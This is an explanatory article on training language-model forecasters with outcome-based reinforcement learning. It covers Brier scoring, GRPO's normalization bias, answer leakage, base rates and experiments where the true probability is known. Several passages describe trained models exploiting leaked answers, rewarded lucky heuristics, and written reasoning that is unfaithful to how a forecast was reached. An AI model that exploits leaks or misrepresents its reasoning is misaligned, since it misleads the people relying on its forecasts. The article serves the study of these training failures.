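# Outcome-based reward for language model forecasters and the risk of rewarding lucky heuristics

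## How language models are trained to forecast, and what can go wrong

A language model can forecast by reading a question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates in March?", writing out some reasoning and ending with a probability, say 70%. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a numerical reward strengthens whatever it did on the better attempts. They usually use an outcome reward, which depends only on the stated probability and what then happened. Worked examples of good forecasting reasoning are hard to find, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, and an outcome reward doesn't require them. But a model can score well either by weighing evidence carefully or by using a rule of thumb that happened to fit the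 training questions, so a good score doesn't show which it has learned to do.

### One question from start to finish

Polymarket is a prediction market, a site where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a given event happens. A contract's market price can be read as the probability of that event. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of its trained model's attempt at the Polymarket question "Will Donald Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30?" The record comes from an evaluation, but training follows the same steps and then updates the model.

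The question comes with written criteria for resolving it as yes or no and a forecast date, here 11 June 2026. The model may use only information from before that date. Afifi and colleagues set the date 7 to 90 days before the question resolves. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) choose it at random between the question's opening and its scheduled close.

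Next the model needs evidence. Turtel and colleagues paste earlier news headlines into the prompt. The forecasting company Mantic describes a separate research phase in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026. Search agents collect material and condense it for the forecasting model. Afifi and colleagues let the forecasting model run up to three web searches itself, and they try to filter out anything written after the forecast date. They also hide the market price, because models that can see it move their forecasts towards it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model forecast the same question on several dates, so that one outcome scores several forecasts made with different amounts of news.

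The reasoning trace is the text the model writes before its forecast. A rollout is one complete attempt, from question to stated probability. In the Iran rollout, the model started with an estimate of 15%, citing Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran and the bad relations since. It then searched for Trump's Iran policy in the 2024 campaign and got back an article from August 2024. The filters rejected two pages it tried to open. By the fourth turn its working estimate had fallen to 10%, but it submitted 20%.

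The question resolved no, so 20% was a good forecast, but the research behind it was weaker. The model was supposed to forecast as if it were June 2026, yet it spent several turns looking for the campaign positions of a candidate in an election that was long over. An outcome reward depends only on the forecast and how the question resolved, so it doesn't penalize this mistake.

Polymarket resolves its own questions, but questions that researchers generate from news articles need another source of answers. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, which reads news from after the forecast date and decides whether the event happened, without seeing the forecasts.

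### Scoring the forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The Iran forecast scored 0.20² = 0.04. Had the meeting taken place, it would have scored 0.80² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. To turn the score into a reward, Afifi and colleagues subtract it from one, so the Iran forecast gets 0.96. A rollout that ends without a forecast gets 0.55, which is less than the 0.75 the model would get by answering 50%.

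The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate. Some groups train on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule but penalizes confident errors far more heavily.

A good Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 30% of the events it puts at 30% occur. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort forecasts into bins by stated probability, compare each bin's average forecast with the share of its events that happened, and average the gaps. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

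A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones, an ability called discrimination. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask of each whether he will become pope. A forecaster who says 1% every time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, since one in five front-runners won and she had said one in ten, but her forecasts are more useful because they separate the front-runners from the rest. Her Brier score is also slightly better (lower), at roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099.

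The first forecaster's 1% is a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen, regardless of the details of the case. Base rates alone can earn a respectable score. On Mantic's test questions, always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3 points on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That is almost half of the 45.8 points that Mantic's trained model earned.

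### From score to update

Most of these groups update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several rollouts on the same question, typically four or eight, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average and weakens those below it. (The original version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues and others drop that step, because it can shift the probability that training favours.)

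Suppose four rollouts on the Iran question end in 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. If the outcome is no, their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, and the average is 0.175. The update makes the first three rollouts more likely, the 10% one most of all, and makes the 70% one less likely. If the outcome is yes, the average is 0.475, and the update makes the 40% and 70% rollouts more likely instead. A single question pushes the model towards whatever happened, even when 30% was the right answer on the evidence. The updates lead the model to the right probability only over many questions, and only if those questions are reasonably independent.

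The update also applies to the whole trace. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues spread it over all the tokens, or word fragments, that the model writes. If one rollout reaches 10% by a sound argument and another by a silly one, both receive the same reinforcement. The reward also does not separate two failures that Ye and colleagues distinguish. A model may miss available evidence, or it may find the evidence but state the wrong probability.

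In the position paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a "simple reward structure" problem. They argue that a model can rarely reach a correct answer in mathematics or programming without sound intermediate steps. In forecasting, they argue, it can move its probability towards 0% or 100% without evidence to justify it and collect a higher reward whenever it picks the right side. A proper scoring rule penalises this unjustified confidence on average, but there may be too few comparable events for that average to emerge, as with US presidential elections, which are held only every four years.

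Their remedy is to add a reasoning-graded reward, which is based on a judge's assessment of how the model researched and reasoned. The judge is usually another model, and it may work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. However, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a coherent reasoning trace is not necessarily faithful, because a model can reach conclusions that its written steps do not support. The judge may then be grading reasoning that had little to do with how the model reached its forecast.

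### Why the questions come from the past

Training takes thousands of scored forecasts, and live questions can take months or years to resolve. Researchers therefore use questions that have already resolved and hide the answers. This is possible because a model's training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. As Chandak and colleagues note, events after the cutoff are still in the future for the model, even if they have already happened.

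The arrangement fails if the answer still reaches the model. Leakage is any route by which the model receives information from after the forecast date, and it has three main forms.

- **Memory.** Developers state cutoffs to warn users about stale knowledge and do not guarantee them. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's release date as the safer limit.
- **Search results.** When they searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, prominent results concerned US politics, a connection that nobody had reason to make until January 2021.
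- **The choice of questions.** Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a birthday she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster who knows in 2025 that the question has already resolved can work out that the answer is no, without knowing anything about her health.

Another risk is that past questions cover only a short period, because they have to fall between the model's cutoff and the present. Mantic's training questions, for example, run from August 2024 to December 2025. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and then has to predict them in a recession.

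Training itself can create leakage. Turtel and colleagues show the model each Polymarket question only once, because on a second pass it starts to learn the outcome instead of how to forecast. Paleka and colleagues note that a model that has just learned who won an election can use that knowledge to answer a question about the earlier primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model practises only on short horizons. It is unclear how much the order matters, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on sorted and shuffled questions.

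### Five sources of a good score

The following questions are invented, and the model scores well on all of them.

A language model might be asked whether Norland's parliament will ratify a fisheries treaty by 30 September. The model finds that two parties with a joint majority have promised their votes, checks that the session runs until the 25th, allows for delays and forecasts an 85% chance of ratification. Parliament then ratifies the treaty. This is the sound use of evidence that training is meant to produce.

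Suppose a language model must forecast whether Norland's health minister will leave office before 1 June. The prompt includes a report that her party has withdrawn its support, but the model's reasoning trace doesn't mention it. The model gives a probability of 4%, the same base rate it uses for any minister over a few weeks. She stays in office, and the forecast receives a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0016, where 0 is perfect.

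Suppose a model is asked, shortly before a close election, "Will Norland suspend its carbon levy by 1 May?" The opposition has promised to suspend the levy. The model treats an opposition victory as settled and answers 90%, and the opposition wins and keeps its promise. The model also does well on forty other training questions that depend on the same election, so all forty-one successes come from being right about one thing. Paleka and colleagues point out that with even odds such a bet fails completely half the time, yet it is more likely to top a ranking than honest probabilities are.

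A model that finds a leaked answer can appear to have done excellent research. For example, a model asked "Will Orrin Motors recall its Model 4 by 15 May?" might open an article dated 2 May. The article itself doesn't reveal the answer, but the website refreshed the sidebar in June, and it now links to advice for owners of recalled cars. The model then gives a probability of 97%. Leaks can also be more direct. Chandak and colleagues found the answer itself in the text of over 40% of the questions they had selected from a news-based generator. When they trained a model on questions without removing such leaks, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned shortcuts.

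Finally, training can reward a forecast that was right by chance. Suppose a model is asked whether Eastport will beat Riverton on Saturday. Its trace contains the argument that teams do better after a midweek rest, it gives a probability of 80%, and Eastport wins. Chandak and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of yes/no questions, because faulty reasoning leads to the right answer about half the time and training then reinforces it. On ten independent questions with even odds, about one in eighteen worthless rules will get eight or more right, and a model tries a great many rules during training.

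### Useful shortcuts and lucky heuristics

Relying on base rates is a legitimate way to forecast. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues studied the explanations people wrote in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The best forecasters referred more often to comparison classes, which are groups of similar past cases that can be used to find a base rate. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One participant speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues call the second approach "a foundational forecasting skill", though they grant that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison.

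Experimental evidence also supports the use of base rates. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some tournament participants to a training module of less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to start from a reference class. Their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of the control group. Because the module taught several principles at once, the improvement cannot be attributed to base rates alone.

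Chang and colleagues also use the 2003 invasion of Iraq to show why base rates are useful. Before the invasion, about 13% of the world's countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had some kind of weapon of mass destruction. American intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that Iraq had such weapons programmes, and policymakers such as President Bush took this as certainty. The base rate could not establish whether Iraq had them, but moving from 17% to "highly probable" requires strong evidence, and Chang and colleagues found no record that analysts had considered the gap.

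So the simplicity of a rule does not count against it. A useful shortcut keeps working on new questions, in new periods and when the evidence changes. A lucky heuristic is a rule that scored well on the training questions by chance, or for reasons that will not hold on new ones. The five sources should behave differently under that test:

| Source of the good score | New questions | New period | Evidence changes |
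|---|---|---|---|
| Sound use of evidence | Still works | Still works | Forecast moves accordingly |
| Base rate alone | Works for events of the same kind | Works while the rate holds | Forecast stays put |
| Shared outcome | Works if the same event decides them | Fails | Forecast stays tied to the assumed event |
| Leaked answer | Works if the leak recurs | Fails once answers do not yet exist | Forecast follows the leak |
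| Chance | Fails | Fails | No dependable response |

Real forecasts mix these sources, and the base rate shows why all three parts of the test matter. The model's 4% for ministers may stay accurate across hundreds of new questions over several years. It becomes a fault only when a minister's party abandons her and the forecast remains at 4%. The 20% on Iran could have the same fault. One could test this by giving the model a report from early June 2026 that both governments had agreed on a date and a venue, and checking whether the forecast changes.

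## What an outcome score rewards in theory

Simple algebra shows which forecasts earn the highest outcome reward on average, and how much luck obscures this on any one question. A model's reasoning affects the reward only through the number it produces, which limits what the model can learn from the reward.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose an event has a true probability q and a model states a probability p. With probability q the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't happen and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

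q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is the same for every forecast. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls it "irreducible randomness". The term (p − q)² is zero when the forecast equals the true probability and grows with the distance between them. For an event with a 30% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 30%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 0%. The same algebra applies if q is only the forecaster's best estimate, so forecasters can't expect a better score from stating a probability they don't believe.

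However, MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that the expected score is flat around its best value, so small errors worsen it very little. An error of ten percentage points worsens it by 0.01, and an error of five points by 0.0025.

The "true probability" of an event depends on what one knows. Ye and colleagues therefore compare three probabilities: the one supported by all the news available on the forecast date, the one supported by the material the model retrieved, and the one the model states. They prove that the expected loss from imperfect forecasting is the sum of an information gap, between the first two, and a reporting gap, between the last two.

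In the Norland health minister example, a model's prompt might include the report that the minister's party has withdrawn its support, and the model might still answer 4%. If ministers leave office 40% of the time after such a withdrawal, the model has a reporting gap of (0.40 − 0.04)², or about 0.13. If the model had never found the report, the same 0.13 would be an information gap.

The proof assumes that no answers have leaked. If one has, the forecast with the best expected score uses the leak, because a proper scoring rule rewards the use of any information that helps predict the outcome, whether or not the model should have had it.

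### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the average Brier score over a set of questions as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The calculation groups the questions by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each group's share and the base rate for the whole set. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is that base rate.

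Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes, and three forecasters answer all of them. The first says 30% every time. The second gives 50% to the fifty questions it considers more likely, 25 of which resolve yes, and 10% to the other fifty, 5 of which resolve yes. The third sorts the questions in the same way but exaggerates, giving 70% to the likelier half and 0% to the rest.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
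|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% or 10% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 70% or 0% | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.195 |

The forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, like the one who gave every cardinal a 1% chance. The exaggerating forecaster has the worst calibration of the three but still scores better than the one who states the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that a forecast is useful in this sense when its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration.

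The questions fix the uncertainty at 0.21, but good forecasters can offset part of it through discrimination. If 50% and 10% are the true probabilities, the best expected score is an irreducible 0.17, the average of q(1 − q). The base-rate forecaster is off by 20 points on every question, which adds 0.20², or 0.04, to its expected score, the same amount that discrimination would have subtracted.

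Calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) cites a 1998 theorem that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the subject.

Resin shows that aiming only for calibration can make predictions worse. One method of adjusting image classifiers cut their miscalibration to about a seventh of its original value, but more than doubled their Brier score and raised the share of images they misclassified from about 5% to 11%. Rewarding a low Brier score avoids this problem because the score also measures discrimination.

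An outcome score also rewards learning the base rate, which is much easier than learning to judge individual questions. Of the 7,076 training questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), 27.0% resolved yes. A model could improve its score on them from 0.25 to 0.197 by always answering 27% instead of 50%, without reading the questions. It can learn the base rate from every question, but the signs that a particular minister is in trouble appear in only a few. The score still rewards forecasts that beat the base rate, but the model has fewer chances to learn how to make them. This may be why Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding outcomes alone can, in some training setups, encourage models to rely on base rates.

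### One group of rollouts

In GRPO, a rollout's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average. Turtel and colleagues use the negative Brier score as the reward and subtract the average without dividing by the spread. They don't reward the reasoning separately.

Suppose a model makes three rollouts on whether Norland's central bank will cut interest rates in March, and the true probability is 20%. The rollouts end in 20%, 30% and 90%. If the bank cuts rates, their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.01, with an average of 0.38. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, with an average of 0.313. Subtracting each score from its group's average gives the advantages:

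| Forecast | Rates cut (20% chance) | Rates not cut (80% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.26 | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| 30% | −0.11 | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| 90% | +0.37 | −0.50 | −0.32 |

The 20% forecast has the highest average advantage, as it should. But one time in five it scores lowest, and the update then strengthens the rollout that forecast 90%. That lucky rollout gets an advantage of +0.37, which is larger than any the 20% forecast receives.

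The 20% forecast beats the 90% forecast by 0.49 on average, but it beats the 30% forecast by only 0.01. Training should therefore discourage forecasts that are far off long before it separates good forecasts from nearly good ones.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) prove in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that, for yes/no questions, the average update is correct up to a constant factor. With G rollouts in a group, the expected advantage is (G − 1)/G times the true advantage, or two thirds of it in a group of three, so the update is smaller but has the same direction. Ye and colleagues extend the result to questions with more than two possible answers. Both results depend on leaving out the division by the spread.

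### How many questions it takes to see past luck

Suppose the true probability of an event is 30%, and a researcher wants to use scores to distinguish a forecast of 30% from one of 35%. The 30% forecast scores better by 0.0325 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.0675 if it does. On average it scores better by 0.0025, but the standard deviation of the difference on one question is 0.046, about eighteen times as large.

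Over N independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.046 divided by the square root of N. The lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, at about 1,340 questions. On 100 such questions, the 35% forecast scores better if 33 or more of the events happen, which has about a 29% chance.

If one forecaster states the true probability q and another is off by d, detecting the error takes 16q(1 − q)/d² questions. At q = 30%, that is about 340 questions for a ten-point error and about 33,600 for a one-point error. Questions with correlated outcomes provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

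MacKay works out the more realistic case in which neither forecaster knows the true probability, and applies it to his mathematics department's prediction tournaments for football championships. He won the 2010 World Cup tournament, which covered 64 matches, by an average of 0.002 over a colleague who had submitted the bookmakers' odds. He calculated that a convincing win would have needed a margin of about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

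Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events. Their repeated forecasts of the same event share one outcome, so they are not independent. A set of that size could not reliably distinguish a forecast of 30% from one of 35%, even if every question had a true probability of 30%.

A model can still improve in training well before anyone could prove it from the scores, because each update is a small step and the lucky and unlucky steps partly cancel. Noise does more damage when the scores are used to pick a winner. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy.

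This happened because the best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones were scattered around the true probabilities, and there were so many of them that a few happened to err towards what occurred. Accuracy mattered more to who won when even the best contestants had sizeable errors. Aldous concedes that his contestants err independently, whereas people working from the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Still, a developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on a hundred questions is running a similar tournament, and may well select a lucky heuristic.

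### One reward for the whole trace

So far the rollouts have been just numbers, but training reinforces text. The credit assignment problem is deciding which parts of a long rollout deserve credit for its result. These forecasting groups give every token in a rollout the same advantage, a practice that goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. According to *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), nearly all current methods for training on checkable answers still do this.

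Suppose the 30% rollout on Norland's interest rates came from counting how often the bank had cut rates in similar conditions, and the 20% rollout came from a claim that the bank never cuts rates in the year after a leap year. On average the leap-year trace gets the larger advantage, 0.17 against 0.16, and the update makes every word of it more likely, including the baseless claim about leap years. *GRAIL* (2026) describes the same fault in mathematics, where training reinforces a flawed step that happens to come before a correct answer as strongly as the steps that led to the answer.

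Wrong steps are common even in solutions that reach the correct answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on 1,000 mathematical solutions by a small Qwen model, each divided into steps. In the solutions with correct answers, 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and a single reward for the whole solution would have reinforced them all. It would also have discouraged correct steps, which made up 49.9% of the steps in the solutions with wrong answers.

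However, a bad argument becomes more common only if it tends to accompany better scores than the model's other arguments do. If the leap-year claim turns up equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts, the updates for and against it cancel over time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about tasks with right and wrong answers. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. If α is greater than β and the groups are large, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. Both are proportional to α − β, so the reward favours sound reasoning more strongly when that difference is larger.

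Wen and colleagues assume that α exceeds β because models learn strong logical habits from their original training text. They also tested the result by comparing a model trained on mathematics with the model it started from, counting an answer as correct only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. The trained model did better at every number of attempts allowed, up to 1,024. Rewarding answers seems to have improved the reasoning, at least in mathematics.

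The same algebra carries over to forecasting if one replaces α and β with the average rewards of sound and unsound reasoning. The difference can then be very small. If sound traces typically miss the true probability by 10 points and unsound ones by 15, their average Brier scores differ by only 0.0125. If sound reasoning in mathematics gave the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 40%, the difference would be 0.5, forty times as large. (These figures are only illustrations.)

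### Is forecasting too easy to reward?

Lee and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the "simple reward structure" of forecasting. They argue that a model has little incentive to learn to search and reason well if it is rewarded for confidence whether or not the evidence supports it.

They add that overfitting does more harm in forecasting. A memorised answer to a mathematical problem is still correct when the problem comes up again. But a model that sees a fair coin land heads and learns to answer 100% will be wrong about the next toss.

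Unsupported confidence makes a forecaster's score worse on average. If an event has a 60% chance, moving a forecast from 60% to 95% improves the Brier score by about 0.16 when the event happens and worsens it by about 0.54 when it doesn't, so the score gets worse by about 0.12 on average.

The argument is much stronger when a model is trained repeatedly on the same small set of questions. Their outcomes are already fixed, so the model would get the best possible score by answering 100% to every question that resolved yes and 0% to the rest. The better it can recognise individual questions, the closer it can get to that score. Lee and colleagues link extreme forecasts to long training and suggest stopping early as one remedy.

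The contrast with mathematics is also less sharp than Lee and colleagues suggest when they consider it "nearly impossible" to reach correct answers there without sound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check the solutions that two models trained on outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, gave to 146 competition problems. The models answered 117 problems correctly, but the reasoning was sound in only 49.6% of those cases. Thirteen of the correct answers were to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and none of them had sound reasoning. Guessing was one of the common faults.

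Newer models do better on a different test. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions. Of 154 correct answers, 24 had an error in the reasoning. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues counted gaps in the logic as flaws, while Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error.

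Unsound reasoning can earn rewards in mathematics too, but much less easily than in forecasting. A wrong method in physics usually earns nothing unless it produces the one exact answer, while a wrong method in forecasting earns nearly full marks if it lands within ten points of the right probability. The forecasting score also depends on luck in how the event turns out, which is absent from a physics problem with a fixed answer. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong.

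Averaging over more questions reduces that luck, but careful and careless reasoning still get the same reward when they produce the same probability. For example, if both traces end in 4%, their rewards are equal whichever way the question resolves. The careful method can get a higher reward only on other questions, where the two methods give different forecasts.

For ministers, those are the cases in which the party has withdrawn its support. Suppose the careful method then gives the correct 40%, while the careless one stays at 4%. By the formula above, it would take about 30 such cases to show the difference at two standard errors, or about 3,000 training questions if one in a hundred is of this kind. If the training set contains no such case, the two methods earn exactly the same reward, so the careless one can survive training and give wrong forecasts later, when a minister loses her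 party's support.

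## Experiments in which the true probability is known

When a model gives a real event a 30% chance, nobody can check whether 30% was right, and judging such forecasts by outcomes takes hundreds or thousands of questions. Some researchers have therefore trained models on tasks where the researchers set the probability, or where past results or trading prices give a close estimate of it. They can then see whether outcome-based reward leads a model to the right probability, and look for the cause when it doesn't.

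### Arithmetic answers turned into coin flips

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, built such a task from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Levy kept the problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75 and trained a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) in three ways. In the first, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one. In the second, it depended on how close the model's answer was to a random target of 100 or 0, with the correct answer used as the percentage chance of 100. A problem with the answer 40, for example, had a 40% chance of getting a target of 100 and a 60% chance of getting 0. In the third, the model was rewarded only for using the right answer format.

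The coin flips put the model in the position of a forecaster trained on outcomes. The reward penalized squared error, as the Brier score does, so an answer of 40 still earned the most on average. But 60% of the time the coin gave 0, and then a rollout that got the sum wrong and answered 25 earned more than one that correctly answered 40.

After 512 problems, the model trained on correct answers got about 75% of them exactly right. The model trained on coin flips got 65%, and the one rewarded only for format got 67.5%. Levy concludes that training on coin flips is usually worse than no feedback. The evidence for that is thin, because the 65% is an average over several runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the coin-flip model is only 2.5 points below the format-only model. In the first two runs, the coin-flip model finished near the model trained on correct answers in one and near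 the format-only model in the other. The ten-point gap between the models trained on correct answers and on coin flips is much clearer, at four standard deviations.

The test is also stricter than a forecasting score. It counts an answer of 41 instead of 40 as wrong, although a forecast with that error would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. The sample of 512 flips is also small, since by the formula in the previous section it takes about 380 questions with a 40% chance to distinguish a forecast of 40% from one of 50%.

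In a note added on 25 October 2026, Levy gives another reason for caution. The training used the original version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division distorts forecasts when outcomes are random.

### Why the division causes overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec discovered the problem in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of yes answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table that learned which of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, to give for each category. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer.

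They compared GRPO with two other training methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and reinforces rollouts whose reward exceeds the prediction. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Unlike GRPO, neither method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Under the original GRPO, the model ended up answering 1% for every category with a rate below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.005 or less for PPO and RLOO. Without the division, GRPO's error fell to 0.002. All the models were equally accurate when Bereket and Leskovec counted any forecast above 50% as a yes, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the fault.

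Discrimination was also worse under the original GRPO. When one question with the answer yes and one with the answer no were picked at random, the yes question had the higher forecast 75% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 82% under the other methods. Because the model now gave only two different forecasts, it could no longer rank a category with a 60% rate below one with a 90% rate.

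A short derivation shows the cause. Suppose the true probability is q and a group's forecasts lie close together around an average of p. Take a rollout whose forecast is p + d, where d is small. If the event happens, its Brier reward exceeds the group's average by about 2(1 − p)d. If the event doesn't happen, it falls short by about 2pd. The average advantage is therefore

q · 2(1 − p)d − (1 − q) · 2pd = 2(q − p)d.

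The update favours higher forecasts when p is below q and lower ones when p is above q. It correctly stops at p = q.

Now let s be the standard deviation of the group's forecasts. The standard deviation of their rewards is about 2(1 − p)s if the event happens and 2ps if it doesn't. Dividing by it leaves an advantage of d/s in the first case and −d/s in the second, and the average becomes

q · d/s − (1 − q) · d/s = (2q − 1)d/s.

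The model's own forecast p no longer appears in the formula, so the update pushes forecasts towards 100% if q is above 50% and towards zero if q is below 50%.

At a forecast of 90%, going one point higher lowers the reward nine times as much if the event doesn't happen as it raises the reward if the event does. This imbalance keeps the forecast at the right value. The division removes it, so both outcomes count equally and the more frequent one determines which way the forecast moves. The same happens with the logarithmic reward that Bereket and Leskovec used.

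For example, suppose the true probability is 30% and three rollouts forecast 28%, 30% and 32%:

| Forecast | Average advantage without division | Divided, event happens | Divided, event doesn't happen | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | −0.0001 | −1.23 | +1.21 | +0.48 |
| 30% | +0.0003 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| 32% | −0.0001 | +1.22 | −1.24 | −0.50 |

The update slightly favours the correct forecast without the division. With the division, it strongly favours 28%, and once the forecasts have moved to 28%, it favours 26%.

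The bias is weak at the start of training. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the division does almost no harm while a model's forecasts are spread evenly between 1% and 99%. The bias grows as the forecasts bunch together, and then reinforces itself.

Ye and colleagues describe the same process as a shifted target. In large groups, the divided update moves forecasts toward a target that gives less weight to an outcome's true probability the more rewards vary under that outcome. If the true probability is 70% and the forecasts cluster there, the target is about 84%. Once they cluster at 84%, the target rises to about 93%. Ye and colleagues prove that on questions with more than two possible answers, the shift can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one answer to another.

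The fault appears with full-sized language models too. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a given gene in human cells would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. On genes the model had not seen in training, the calibration error was 0.29 with the original GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods. The better-calibrated models' forecasts did not become extreme, even after about fifteen passes through roughly 6,000 training questions, although Lee and colleagues worry that long training on outcomes drives forecasts to extremes.

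Ye and colleagues made the comparison on Polymarket questions, using a Brier score that sums the errors over all possible answers and so runs from 0 to 2. Under a logarithmic reward, the model scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. Under a Brier reward, it scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, but about half of that gap arose because the model trained with the division produced more invalid forecasts, which got the worst possible score.

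The division biases only one of the two versions of the arithmetic experiment. It pushes an answer of 40 towards 0 when the target is a coin flip, but changes only the size of the update when the target is the correct answer, because that target is the same every time. The ten-point gap between the versions therefore combines the effect of luck with the effect of a faulty update. Levy regrets not applying the correction and says the omission weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

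### Football forecasts and a reward without luck

American football is a real setting in which the probability is nearly known. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state, at any point in a National Football League game, the probability that the team with the ball will win. Betting odds during the game give an independent estimate to compare with the model's.

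Rewarding the model by its Brier score against the actual result made its calibration worse. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, since each result is a single draw from the probability the model is trying to estimate.

Luck alone is an incomplete explanation, because the calibrated models in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation also learned from single outcomes. But those outcomes were independent. Football data contain fewer independent outcomes than the number of plays suggests, because all the plays in a game, well over a hundred, share one result.

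The second reason is that the update changes the written reasoning along with the final number. Singh and colleagues found that it turned the model's reasoning into incoherent arguments.

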